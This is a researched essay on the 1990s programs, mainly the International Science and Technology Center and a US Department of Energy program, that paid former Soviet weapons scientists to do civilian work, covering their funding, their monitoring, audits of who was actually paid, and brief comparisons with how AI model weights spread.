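# Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay, and what it shows about controlling AI models

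## Soviet weapons experts after 1991 and what it means for expertise to move

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, hundreds of thousands of its citizens had spent their careers working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or on the missiles that carry them. Western governments feared that some of these weapons scientists (a term that includes engineers) would sell their skills to states that wanted such weapons. The spread of these weapons, or of the ability to make them, is called proliferation. From 1992, the United States, the European Community and Japan worked out with Russia a way to pay weapons scientists to do civilian research instead, a policy called redirection.

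Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now pay doctors, programmers and scientists to help train them. Each trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Whether methods for keeping weapons scientists in place would also work on these files depends on how expertise passes from one holder to another.

### The workforce and its collapse

The Soviet nuclear weapons complex had ten closed cities. Kosminsky (1992) pointed out in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, a Heritage Foundation policy paper, that official maps showed none of them. Two of the cities, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, housed the laboratories that designed the warheads, rough equivalents of Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. Residents lived well by Soviet standards, in "somewhat splendid isolation" according to the Office of Technology Assessment's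 *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994), a study for the US Congress. Zinberg (1995) recalls in *The Missing Link?*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that the authorities often treated foreign travel as a reward for loyalty to the party, and that anyone at a scientific meeting could pick out the KGB member of the Soviet delegation.

State funding for research had been shrinking since about 1985, and much of what remained disappeared after 1991. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reviewed the Moscow center through which foreign governments paid weapons scientists. Arzamas-16 told the review committee that its state budget was about a quarter of its pre-1991 level. The Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St. Petersburg, gave the committee a fuller breakdown. Salaries rose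 from 25 percent of its spending in 1991 to 65 percent in 1995, while research and equipment fell from 40–50 percent to 5–7 percent. The director estimated that the whole budget was about 5 percent of its 1991 value in real terms. The institute still paid its staff, though badly, and had almost no money left for research and equipment.

The usual estimate of a mid-level researcher's pay was 100 dollars a month. The National Research Council calls this estimate "oft-repeated", which suggests that it did not come from a survey of payrolls. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer 2000), by the first director of the Moscow center, gives less than 50 dollars for senior scientists in the early 1990s. Inflation was so high that both figures could be right for different years. Neither includes housing and health care, which institutes now handled in different ways.

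Comparisons within Russia are easier to trust. In June 1993 a scientist with a Doctor of Sciences, a degree that takes several years of research beyond a Western PhD, earned less than a railroad conductor. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a scientist needed $300 to $400 a month to live on in 1994, three or four times the usual salary. Scientists often went unpaid. Staff at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 went two months without wages in the late spring of 1993 and held protest rallies in June, after which their pay resumed. Managers had told scientists at the weapons laboratories to grow their own vegetables.

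Weapons designers lost status as well as pay. They had been an elite, but the government now had little use for the work they did best. Schweitzer reports that by the end of the decade, Russians ranked businessmen, bankers and politicians as the most respected professions and put scientists and engineers at the bottom, next to soldiers.

Most of those who left their laboratories stayed in Russia and went into trade or business. Estimates of how many left the country vary widely. Zinberg repeats a Russian ministry's estimate that 90,000 scientists left in 1991 alone. The Russian Centre for Science Research and Statistics counted slightly over 2,000 emigrants a year from the whole science sector between 1990 and 1993, and called the origin of the sensational totals in circulation "a mystery". The National Research Council relied on the centre's count, which also fits better with Schweitzer's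 finding that, after the large Jewish emigration at the start of the 1990s, fewer than 1 percent of the remaining researchers emigrated. None of these figures separates weapons scientists from other scientists.

### Five hundred people or sixty thousand

Estimates of how many weapons scientists mattered for proliferation differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they count different people.

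| Origin of the estimate | Number | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CIA director's testimony, January 1992, in Kosminsky | nearly 1,000,000 | Everyone involved in producing nuclear weapons |
| The same testimony | 1,000–2,000 | People able to design a nuclear weapon |
| An analyst at MIT, in Kosminsky | 3,000–5,000 | People with experience of making plutonium or enriching uranium |
| Range in Zinberg | 2,000–6,000 | Nuclear experts, leaving out most weapons-assembly engineers |
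| Washington's early working figure, in Schweitzer | 500 | People able to lead a program: 200 nuclear, 200 rocket, 100 chemical and biological |
| National Research Council | 10,000–20,000, plus 40,000–50,000 | Core researchers on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Russia, plus others with knowledge of interest to a foreign program |
| Schweitzer | 60,000 | Specialists with skills of use to a foreign program: 30,000 aerospace, 20,000 nuclear, 10,000 chemical and biological |

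The figure of 500 rests on the idea that the dangerous people are those who could lead a weapons program. Schweitzer thought this badly wrong because most of the countries in question already had such leaders, many trained at good American and European universities. In his view, these countries lacked narrower specialists, above all engineers and technicians with experience turning a working device or a microbe into a usable weapon. If that is right, the relevant number is in the tens of thousands.

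The two largest estimates below a million are not independent, because the National Research Council took its figures from the Moscow center through Schweitzer. He had also run a program that could claim more money the bigger the problem was. His argument about engineers does not depend on the exact count, and 60,000 is best read as an order of magnitude. So is the million, which covers only nuclear weapons in the CIA testimony but all weapons and missiles in Schweitzer's book.

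### What governments feared in 1991 and 1992

Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told a Senate committee on 15 January 1992 that one or two thousand nuclear scientists might emigrate or sell their know-how. He said this "so-called brain drain problem" worried the United States more than the loss of materials or weapons (quoted in Zinberg). In *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, the former US officials Alessi and Lehman (1998) recall a similar fear of a mass exodus of weapons designers, testers and fabricators.

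A month after the Gates testimony, Kosminsky named Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea as the countries he expected to recruit the scientists. The first four had bought arms from the Soviet military or worked closely with it. He expected the scientists to help with atomic, biological and chemical weapons and with ballistic missiles, and he also named terrorist groups as possible customers.

Outside help could change some weapons programs more than others. Gates (1992), in *1992 Congressional Hearings*, described several programs to a House panel in March. He said Iran was seeking a nuclear weapon and would probably not have one before 2000, "barring significant technical input from abroad". Its chemical weapons program was crude, and the CIA suspected it was working on biological weapons. Iraq had kept its nuclear scientists, and fissile material from abroad could speed up its nuclear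 program most. It might also need some foreign help to build Scud-type missiles again. North Korea was putting together everything it needed to make weapons-grade material without help from abroad. On this account, a few experienced foreigners could have sped up Iran's nuclear program the most.

There was little evidence that anyone was recruiting Soviet weapons experts. According to press reports, Iran and Libya were courting them, and other reports placed agents from several Middle Eastern countries in Moscow. The CIA had not verified any sale of nuclear weapons or materials. Before December 1992, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, there had been only rumors and vague statements by Russian officials. That month Russian authorities stopped more than 50 rocket specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea, but even this may have been a sting operation. As of 1994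 the office knew of no confirmed case of nuclear expertise migrating. In *Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing*, testimony posted by Iran Watch, a website on Iran's weapons programs, a witness attributed most reported transfers to scams, hoaxes or exaggeration, though a few transfers of sensitive technology had taken place.

Some people also had reasons to exaggerate the danger. A Russian deputy minister who warned of "hundreds of big and small Chernobyls" wanted his ministry to control $400 million of American aid, and Kosminsky says the minister admitted this to a reporter. An anonymous American reviewer quoted by Zinberg called the whole scare "self-serving misinformation". But the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence against the danger than it seems, because failed smuggling comes to light more often than successful smuggling.

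The mass exodus that newspapers predicted in 1992 never came, but the total number of emigrants was a poor measure of the danger. Zinberg points out that if five scientists go to work for Iran or Libya, the harm is the same whether 100 or 100,000 leave in total. Small numbers were enough to justify the worry, and emigration statistics could not show whether those few had gone.

### Four ways for expertise to leave

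Brain drain, narrowly defined, means permanent emigration. More broadly, it also covers knowledge that leaves through consulting and teaching. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who write on Russia and its neighbors, counts people who still live in Russia but travel abroad to sell what they know. The distinction matters because what the original employer keeps depends on how the knowledge leaves.

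When a scientist emigrates, his laboratory loses his working hours and any skills that only he had, but it keeps its files, its equipment and the colleagues who learned beside him. Emigrants can also stay in contact with their old institutes. Physicists from Moscow's Landau Institute who became professors in Minnesota kept in touch by e-mail and fax and could return for seminars and examinations.

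When an expert consults for a foreign client, his laboratory keeps him and loses a few weeks of his time. Schweitzer thought expertise was more likely to leave through short, officially approved trips than through emigration. It could also leave without anyone traveling. A Los Alamos employee working in Moscow described foreign trade offices that gave research institutes one piece of a nuclear project at a time. In that arrangement the institute itself sells the work, so border guards have no one to stop. The director of a Moscow institute told Zinberg that a foreign power could also set up a laboratory for a scientist in Switzerland.

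An employer loses almost nothing when its expert teaches, because he keeps his knowledge, and the student's country gains someone who can work for decades and teach others. In early 1995, after Russia agreed to sell Iran nuclear power reactors, 150 Iranians were due to go to Russia to study nuclear engineering. Such courses are legal and serve civilian reactors, so they are hard to object to and hard to police.

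Copying documents leaves the least trace. If an employee copies drawings and hands over the copies, the laboratory still has the originals, its staff and its equipment, and may never learn of the transfer. Payments can do little to prevent this, since a scientist who accepts a salary for civilian work may already have sold copies.

### Skill, drawings and files

A person who has built something many times has tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes from practice and cannot be fully written down. At one former biological weapons laboratory near Moscow, engineers had built devices that sprayed bacteria-laden dust fine enough for animals to breathe in, and had refined them through experiments on rats and mice. Schweitzer calls the ability to make such a spray a key bottleneck in producing a weapon. He says the 60,000 specialists he describes had years of direct experience in laboratories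 and on test ranges, which most countries lack. A buyer gets most of that experience by hiring the engineer and little of it from documents.

Economists also distinguish rival goods from non-rival ones, as Paul Romer did in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), a paper on why economies grow. One person's use of a rival good keeps others from using it. A person's skill is rival because that person can only be in one place at a time. A design is non-rival because any number of people can follow it at once, and it survives the person who drew it. Romer treated whether an owner can keep others out as a separate question, so a secret blueprint is still non-rival, and only its secrecy limits its spread.

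Suppose ten foreign laboratories want the help of one engineer who works 2,000 hours a year. One laboratory can have all of that time, or each can have 200 hours, about five weeks, but the total doesn't change. Every hour that a civilian project pays for is an hour that no weapons program gets. If the laboratories want a drawing instead, all ten can use complete copies at the same time, and an eleventh needs only another copy. Paying the drawing's owner to do something else takes no copy out of use. But when a part cracks in testing and the drawing does not explain why, the laboratories must again compete for the engineer's time.

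An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to examples and ratings supplied by its developers, who hire experts to write many of these for specialized subjects. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run many copies of the model at once. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep it on their own machines and sell access to the answers. The computers are still rival goods, since a chip busy with one user's question is not free for another's, but the file is as non-rival as a drawing. Unlike a drawing, a running model can answer follow-up questions, which used to take an engineer's time.

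Expert labor, the work of people with scarce training, can therefore reach a user either directly from the expert or through a product that records some of it. In 1992, governments dealt almost entirely with labor that came directly from experts. They could find these people, offer them wages and watch at least some of them. In 1995, the United States and the former Soviet states were monitoring several hundred nuclear scientists by agreement. The next question is what changes when a file holds the expert labor instead.

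## The International Science and Technology Center and how it paid weapons scientists

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow was one of the main channels through which foreign governments paid weapons scientists. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia founded it by an agreement of November 1992, and it made its first grants in March 1994. Russia later withdrew, and the center is now based in Kazakhstan.

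### Two years from proposal to first grant

Germany proposed an international program of this kind in 1991, before any other Western country. In February 1992 Germany, the United States and Russia proposed a joint plan. The European Community then took Germany's place, and Japan joined. Some scientists at the American weapons laboratories already knew their Soviet counterparts from a joint experiment in 1988 on verifying limits on nuclear tests, and Alessi and Lehman recount that exchange visits began almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved. The American visitors could see how badly their colleagues were living but had no large sums to give them.

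In November 1991 Congress had already set aside $400 million of the defense budget to help the former Soviet Union transport, store, guard and destroy its weapons, in what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. The first American contribution to the center, $25 million, came from this program. By 1996 the program had received $1.5 billion, of which the center's share was $49 million, or about 3 percent.

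The four parties signed the founding agreement in Moscow on 27 November 1992. Its first objective is to give weapons scientists opportunities to redirect their talents to civilian work. Its broader objectives are to help solve national and international technical problems, support peaceful research, ease the move to a market economy, and bring scientists from the former Soviet states into international science. The word "opportunities" mattered later, when critics complained that the center's grant recipients were still working on weapons.

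According to the National Research Council, each funding party chose the projects it would pay for and put nothing into a common pool. A Governing Board with a member from each founding party set policy and approved projects. An American ran the center, with deputies from the other parties. The staff had diplomatic status, and the center had broad exemptions from taxes and customs duties.

The diplomatic status alarmed the Russian parliament, where as many as five committees debated the agreement. Opponents said that foreign staff could spy without fear of punishment and that auditors would get into highly sensitive sites. They also expected illegal currency dealing and thought the agreement protected Russian intellectual property too weakly. Alessi and Lehman blame bad timing. Translating the text into all the official languages of the European Community took part of 1992, and by the time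 it was ready, the parliament was fighting President Yeltsin over almost everything.

Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in September 1993, before it had ratified the agreement. In December the four parties signed a protocol that set up the center temporarily, and it officially opened on 2 March 1994. According to *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, a profile by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, the agreement was in force only provisionally, pending ratification by the new parliament, the Duma. As of 1998 the Duma had not ratified it.

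The delay covered some of the worst years. Staff at the warhead laboratories held protest rallies over unpaid wages in June 1993, nine months before the center could pay anyone. The International Science Foundation, a separate body that began work in 1992, helped sooner. It gave out more than 25,000 emergency grants of $500, about five months' pay for a mid-level researcher, but its money was for basic research and not specifically for weapons scientists. During the wait, Schweitzer, the center's first director, and his staff wrote procedures and prepared proposals in offices that Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy had found for them. At its first meeting, the board approved projects for thousands of scientists.

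### How a grant reached a scientist

To apply for a grant with several partner institutes, scientists at a warhead laboratory such as Arzamas-16 wrote a proposal that named the people who would do the work and gave each one's specialty and experience. Most had never competed for research money, and the center's project managers spent a good deal of time helping them write. The proposal then went to a Russian government agency. The center received only the proposals this agency approved, so Russia decided which of its weapons scientists could apply.

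If the agency agreed, the center's staff checked the science and the number of weapons scientists on the team, then sent the proposal to every government on the board. Alessi and Lehman describe the review in Washington. The State Department passed the proposal to scientists from the national laboratories, who judged its technical merit. Officials from several departments checked it against American policy on proliferation. Reviewers also looked for dual use, meaning results that would serve weapons as well as civilian purposes. Each proposal received a technical grade, a ruling on whether the team included enough weapons scientists, and a policy approval or refusal. It also received a priority rating, because there was not enough money for all the good projects.

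The Governing Board met about three times a year and decided by consensus. One funder could pay for a whole project, or several could split the cost, but every member had to accept the project, including those that paid nothing. By 1996 the reviewers were struggling to keep up, and the four parties admitted in their own review that it was "difficult or impossible" for the center's Scientific Advisory Committee to meet the board's deadlines.

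After the board approved a project and the center settled the details with the institutes, the center deposited the team members' salaries in their own bank accounts. Research money normally went through the institute, and the National Research Council found that a new contract there rarely raised anyone's pay, because the money went to salaries that were already months overdue. The center let institutes keep only 10 percent of a grant for overhead. Russia did not tax the payments, and it also covered the scientists' health benefits and housing and the upkeep of the buildings.

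Even when scientists were paid directly, the institute's director kept some control over pay. He could move a grant holder's state salary, or other research money, to colleagues without grants to keep pay roughly equal. When he did, the foreign grant in effect also helped people whom no funder had chosen.

By mid-1998 the center had put nearly $175 million into 593 projects with 21,000 participants. The average project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. The funding came to about $8,300 per participant, or $280 a month over 30 months, though participants received less because grants also had to cover equipment and overhead. This was still a large raise for someone earning the usual $100 a month. Alessi and Lehman call the result "a living wage".

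Scientists reported to the center every quarter, and project managers had to visit each project at least once a year. In 1996 each manager monitored about 16 projects and also helped applicants with new ones, and the National Research Council expected the staff to be overloaded soon. The council suggested giving some of the monitoring to the Western scientists who had signed up as collaborators. That was optimistic, since many collaborators managed one brief visit a year and the center's grants could not pay for their travel.

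Monitoring was hardest in the closed cities. Foreigners had to request visits months ahead and get approval from the Ministry of Atomic Energy. Audits at Arzamas-16 took the center's staff into classified areas. Some Russian researchers and officials there suspected the visitors from countries without nuclear weapons of looking for weapons technology. Even a perfect audit could only have confirmed that the civilian project was going ahead, not how the scientist spent the rest of his week.

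### Who counted as a weapons scientist

The center set no minimum share of weapons scientists for a project. Each funder made its own rule. The American rule, called the Purity of Objective Criteria, required at least 60 percent of a project's staff to have weapons-related experience. The rest could be civilians, and Alessi and Lehman say the center often welcomed them because a weapons designer who moved to an unfamiliar field needed colleagues who knew it.

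In 1998 Alessi and Lehman described a looser practice, in which the United States required most of a project's scientists to come from weapons work only if it paid the whole cost. When it shared the cost, it accepted a "significant percentage", which could be below half. The 60 percent rule may by then have applied only to projects that the United States funded alone. The National Research Council did not make this distinction in 1996.

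The rule counted people, so a team could pass even if its weapons scientists did little of the work. It also relied on career histories that applicants wrote and a Russian agency approved. The National Research Council believed that the 1,200 grant holders at Arzamas-16 came from the weapons field, but admitted this was hard to verify.

The rule also did not distinguish among kinds of weapons. The table compares the backgrounds of people on the center's projects in 1995 with Schweitzer's later estimate of where the 60,000 specialists with dangerous skills had worked.

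| Background | People on the center's projects, 1995 (National Research Council) | Schweitzer's 60,000 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 63% | 33% |
| Missiles and aerospace | 16% | 50% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 7% | 17% |
| Other | 14% | none |

Nuclear scientists got far more than their share. Schweitzer's count is rough, and his aerospace group may be wider than the center's missile group, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain all of it. The Ministry of Atomic Energy had housed the center and helped staff it, and the American laboratories already knew their nuclear counterparts. The warhead laboratories at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 were among the institutes with the most grants.

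The National Research Council thought the 7 percent for chemical and biological weapons was far too low for the threat. The figure was low partly because of secrecy. Russian leaders had not acknowledged in any detail what the biological institutes had done, and the US government knew little about those that the military ran. The State Research Center for Applied Microbiology at Obolensk, south of Moscow, had lost half its staff since 1990. Researchers there acknowledged that many of the best scientists had left, but they did not know, or would not say, where they had gone. The council's committee had the impression that they had moved to the West or changed profession. By March 1996, Obolensk had received five grants worth just over $900,000 in total.

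### The 1996 assessment

The committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. Smaller groups of its members went to Arzamas-16 and Obolensk. According to the National Research Council, by March 1996 about 12,500 people had received some salary support from the center, on average for half their time. Some institutes got between 10 and 50 percent of their budget from the center, but the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research institute in Moscow with other income, got less than 2 percent. At Arzamas-16, 1,200 of the roughly 20,000 staff had grants.

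The committee concluded that the center had met its first objective and that the research was good. Engineers who had worked on the Soviet supersonic airliner were studying how to reduce drag and noise in a successor. At Arzamas-16, one group was developing a laser method for finding leaks in gas pipelines, with the gas company Gazprom in mind as a customer. Another was working on safe storage for plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

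The committee was less impressed by the center's efforts to prepare scientists for a market economy. Russian industry outside aerospace did almost no research and had no capital to use new inventions. Most weapons scientists had never had to think about customers, and the committee summed up the common attitude as "We have a product, so you should buy it". It met one researcher whose laser instruments had brought in more orders than he could accept, and called him an exception. Grants were temporary, so a scientist whose project had no buyer would soon need another one. The founders recognized that one or two years of support would not change a career.

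The evidence behind the favorable verdict was weak in places. Most of the people the committee met either held grants or ran institutes that wanted more grants, and one official at the Ministry of Atomic Energy called the center "our only hope". No one admitted to the committee that core weapons scientists had left for hostile countries, and the committee wrote that this did not surprise it. It credited the center with helping to prevent such departures, but thought it also helped that Russia still controlled the movements of people with security clearances and that most of the scientists wanted to go on working in their own country.

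Those controls were tightest in the closed cities. The committee thought foreign recruiters were less likely to lure someone away from Arzamas-16 than from elsewhere, because it was remote and movement was restricted. Yet Arzamas-16 was one of the places with the most grants. If the aim was to keep people from leaving, much of the money went to scientists who could hardly have left anyway. The case for paying them is better if the worry is that they might sell knowledge from home. The committee had no way to measure that, but a later audit and a survey of 602 scientists tested the effect of grants more directly.

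### The other half of the week

If a grant pays for half of a scientist's time, someone else pays for the rest. In 1995 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, noted that most grant holders were still employed by institutes that did weapons work and might be spending some of their time on it. The auditors viewed the center favorably overall and never claimed that its money was paying for weapons, but several newspapers, working from a draft of the audit, suggested that it might be.

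The center's officials conceded that grants did not always cover a scientist's full time. They said the center meant to offer other work so that fewer people would be tempted to sell their skills abroad, and had never meant to stop every weapons scientist from doing weapons research at home. The National Research Council found no evidence that the center's money had supported military work. It thought part-time support was desirable because it was enough to encourage openness and contact with foreign scientists.

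The officials had a good answer on nuclear proliferation. Russia already had thousands of warheads, and a designer who spent half his week on them did little to help Iran or Libya get one. It mattered more that he had a reason not to work for them. But this did not address the worry of some in Congress about Russia's own forces. An institute that got half of a designer's wages from abroad could more cheaply keep him working on Russian weapons the rest of the time.

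The answer is weakest for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them, and in 1992 Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research. It also agreed with the United States and Britain on a process to resolve doubts about this, but the process had stalled by 1996. Research on defense against biological weapons is legal and looks almost the same as offensive research until the last stages of building a weapon. A microbiologist whom the center paid for half the week could therefore have spent the other half on a program that Russia had promised to close, and neither the center nor its auditors would have been able to tell.

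Payments could also do little to stop a scientist determined to give secrets away. The National Research Council had in mind Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working on the Allied bomb project. One or two people like him could do damage without emigrating. The committee thought the center could reduce the incentive to sell knowledge but could not by itself prevent espionage.

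### Growth and a change of work

By mid-1996 the United States had contributed $64 million to the center, the European Union $53.5 million and Japan $17 million. The center was much larger by the mid-2000s. In its annual report for 2005, ISTC listed 163 new projects worth $51.3 million and 512 regular projects under way. That year it paid $43.9 million directly to 24,984 scientists and team members, or about $1,760 each, which is less than $150 a month. The 1998 totals come to about $280 a month, but that figure includes equipment and overhead as well as pay. A typical grant in 2005 must have supplemented another income.

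Nearly 300 outside organizations, which the center called partners, could also commission work through it. In Belarus they included the manufacturer 3M, the physics laboratory CERN and the US National Cancer Institute. In 2005 partners supplied $21.5 million, about two-fifths of the new project money. Their involvement partly answered the 1996 complaint that few projects had customers, although a research contract from a foreign agency does not mean that a project has a product it can sell.

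The subjects had also changed by 2005, when biotechnology and the life sciences made up 27 percent of the work, more than any other field, followed by the environment, physics and nuclear reactors. The center may still have been neglecting biological weapons scientists, because the figure describes project topics, not the backgrounds of the people doing the work.

Some projects stayed close to the scientists' weapons work. With American money, the laboratory at Arzamas-16, by then called Sarov again, developed a test stand for studying how conducting shells collapse inward, with explosive-driven generators as one source of power. It also ran three joint experiments with Los Alamos on how materials begin to fail under shock. A team centered at a university in Kyrgyzstan used European money to study new explosives for underwater demolition. Such work has civilian uses, but it also maintained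 skills that matter for weapons. Reviewers who refused every project with a possible military use would have had little to offer the people they most wanted to reach, because a warhead designer is most useful, and probably happiest, working close to what he knows.

| When | Projects | Money | People | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 236 | not given | about 12,500 | National Research Council |
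| Mid-1998 | 593 | nearly $175 million | 21,000 | Alessi and Lehman |
| 2005 alone | 163 new | $51.3 million in new grants | 24,984 paid | ISTC |
| Since the founding, as of August 2025 | over 4,500 | not given | over 76,000 | Government of Kazakhstan |
| Since the founding, undated | more than 4,700 | over $1.5 billion | over 85,000 | ISTC |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The first comes from the Government of Kazakhstan's *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025) and the second from the center's standard description of itself. The center now approves only a few research projects at a meeting, so the difference of 200 projects and 9,000 people probably reflects a different way of counting. Neither total is a count of former Soviet weapons scientists, because both include projects in about 100 countries and the American rule alone allowed two-fifths of a team to have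 no weapons background.

### Russia leaves

In 2005 the center's board was already asking what the center was for. Its chairman, Ronald Lehman, who had co-written the 1998 article praising the center, wrote in the annual report that the center had to take account of its success in reducing "some legacy problems". He announced a strategic review, to finish in 2006, and asked, among other questions, how the members should share the costs and benefits.

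In April 2010 the Russian government announced that it would withdraw from the agreement. (An official quoted in The Astana Times' *Nazarbayev University to Host International Science and Technology Centre* dates the announcement to 2011, but he may have been thinking of a later formal step.) By then the center had spent more than a billion dollars. Schweitzer, in *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*, a history of the center, puts part of the blame on the United States and the other funders, who kept treating Russia as a recipient of aid and did not see that this approach had to change over time. In 1998, by contrast, Alessi and Lehman had attributed the center's success to the founders' treatment of Russia as an equal partner.

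Secrecy was an older source of friction. Members of parliament had objected to foreign auditors in 1993, and staff at Arzamas-16 were still suspicious of them in 1995. Once the Russian government could pay its own laboratories again, it probably found the auditors' visits harder to accept. The center had leverage in the early years because Russia needed its money, especially when the warhead laboratories were paying their staff late or not at all.

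The center moved to Nazarbayev University in Astana, Kazakhstan, in 2015. *ISTC Opens Headquarters in Kazakhstan*, in The Astana Times, lists its funders at that time as the United States, the European Union, Japan, Norway and South Korea. Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan were also members. Russia, which had most of the weapons scientists the center was created to pay, was no longer a member.

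Its work today is mostly ordinary research cooperation. ISTC reported that its board, still chaired by Lehman, met online on 18 December 2025 and approved three projects, all with Japanese funding. Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center will study how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination. Researchers in Tajikistan will try to make hydrogen with sunlight, and a team in Armenia will try to make it from farm waste.

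### The sister center in Ukraine

Ukraine also had weapons scientists when the Soviet Union broke up, and in 1993 it set up the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, based in Kyiv, with the United States, Canada and European partners. The first objective in its founding agreement, excerpted on the website Lexaris under *to establish a science and technology centre in Ukraine*, is almost word for word that of the Moscow center. Scientists in other former Soviet states could also take part, and the center later opened branches in Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan.

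Over three decades it gave more than $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*. That is about $200,000 a project, less than the Moscow center's average in the 1990s. In 2022 Russia's defense ministry accused the center of funding American research on biological weapons, which the center and Western governments denied. Its board met in Moldova in September 2025, with American representatives present, and approved $16.2 million in funding for that year.

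On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directs federal agencies to withdraw as soon as possible from 31 United Nations bodies and 35 other organizations, including the center. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the 66 bodies together as "anti-American, useless, or wasteful". The State Department listed general faults, including mismanagement and redundancy, without saying which applied to the center.

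The United States had long provided a significant part of the Ukrainian center's budget, but Militarnyi's *USA stopped co-financing Ukrainian Science and Technology Center* reported that all American funding would stop. The European Union still funds the center. Euromaidan Press sees a renewed danger that unpaid scientists will sell what they know, because the war has displaced many Ukrainian researchers. That is possible, but few of them can be the Soviet weapons scientists the center was set up to help, since a weapons designer who was 40 in 1991 is now about 75.

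The center in Astana is not on Trump's list. ISTC recorded the United States among the members at its board meeting in November 2024, and the board met again in Armenia on 21 and 22 October 2026. ISTC's news that autumn included a conference in Bishkek on diseases that pass from animals to people, a training course on measuring seismic waves, and the opening by the United States and Kazakhstan of a classroom with a reactor simulator in Almaty. The classroom is a sign that Washington still cooperates with Kazakhstan on nuclear matters, but not that it still pays into the center. Trump's memorandum left room for further withdrawals, since his review of international organizations was still going on.

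## Whether the payments worked: an audit and a survey of 602 scientists

The centers in Moscow and Kyiv published totals that show money reached scientists, but not whether anyone turned down a foreign offer because of it. In 2007 American auditors checked similar totals in a US Department of Energy program. By then two researchers had asked 602 Russian scientists whether they would work in countries such as Iran. An economist later compared scientists who just qualified for an emergency grant with those who just missed it.

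### Pay now, a job later

The Department of Energy, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, started the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention in 1994. The program added to weapons scientists' salaries while they did civilian work. The department hoped to eventually place them in private companies, so that they would no longer need foreign grants.

A project usually began at one of the department's national laboratories, which looked for an institute in Russia or Ukraine with a technology that might sell. The project also needed an American company as a partner. The company had to match the department's contribution, in cash or in staff time and equipment, and join the United States Industry Coalition, an association that checked each proposal for commercial prospects. The department had earlier funded 447 projects without a company to reach scientists quickly, but it later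 stopped funding such projects.

The department sent the salaries through the centers in Moscow and Kyiv or through the U.S. Civilian Research and Development Foundation, because all three could pay people without losing money to foreign taxes. Scientists had to declare any weapons experience before they received any money.

By 2007 the department had spent about $309 million. It reported that it had supplemented the salaries of 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and had helped create 2,790 long-term jobs in private companies. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cast doubt on both totals. GAO had audited the Moscow center in 1995 under its earlier name, the General Accounting Office.

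### Who received the money

GAO examined 207 of the program's 929 projects. It chose them by judgment, based on their size, location, supervising laboratory and claimed commercial success, and warned that the findings could not be generalized to the whole program. In 42 of these projects nobody had been paid yet, and another 14 were inactive. A further 54 had missing or unreliable records, often because the department had not collected lists of participants before 2000. That left 97 projects with usable payment records.

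| People on the 97 projects | Number | Pay received | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,453 | $25.1 million | $3,900 |
| Claimed weapons experience | 2,981 | $15.0 million | $5,000 |
| Claimed none | 3,472 | $10.1 million | $2,900 |
| Born in 1970 or later | 972 | $3.6 million | $3,700 |

The second row and the averages follow from GAO's totals. Fifty-four percent of the people on these projects did not claim any experience with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They received less on average, so three-fifths of the pay still went to people who did claim it. Someone born in 1970 was 21 when the Soviet Union dissolved, and GAO thought the 972 youngest people were unlikely to have contributed to Soviet weapons.

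After GAO first criticized the program in 1999, Congress had forbidden the department to supplement the income of anyone who had not worked on such weapons or the missiles that carry them. The department's own guidance set a lower standard, that at least 60 percent of a project's participants have relevant experience from before 1991. Even so, 58 of the 97 projects did not meet it. On a project to develop a high-power accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid claimed no weapons experience. Representatives of five national laboratories told GAO that they aimed for 50 percent, and the representative of another did not know there was a minimum.

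The laboratories also disagreed about young scientists. An official at Argonne thought it fair to question including anyone born after the mid-1960s. A Los Alamos representative wanted to bring in people born in 1980 or later, and senior officials at Livermore argued that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. Tacit knowledge does pass from older colleagues to younger ones, but the same argument would justify paying almost anyone at a weapons institute. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited said the money helped them hire and keep young people, who might otherwise have gone to the United States or Western Europe.

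Participants described their own backgrounds, and the institute's director and a ministry certified what they wrote. Some may have kept quiet about weapons work. Three laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade them to ask about it. When another audit agency reported that 90 percent of the people on one project lacked weapons experience, officials at the Pacific Northwest laboratory called the finding "just plain wrong" and said the participants were under orders not to discuss their past. GAO replied that nothing had stopped the participants from declaring their weapons experience on their payment forms.

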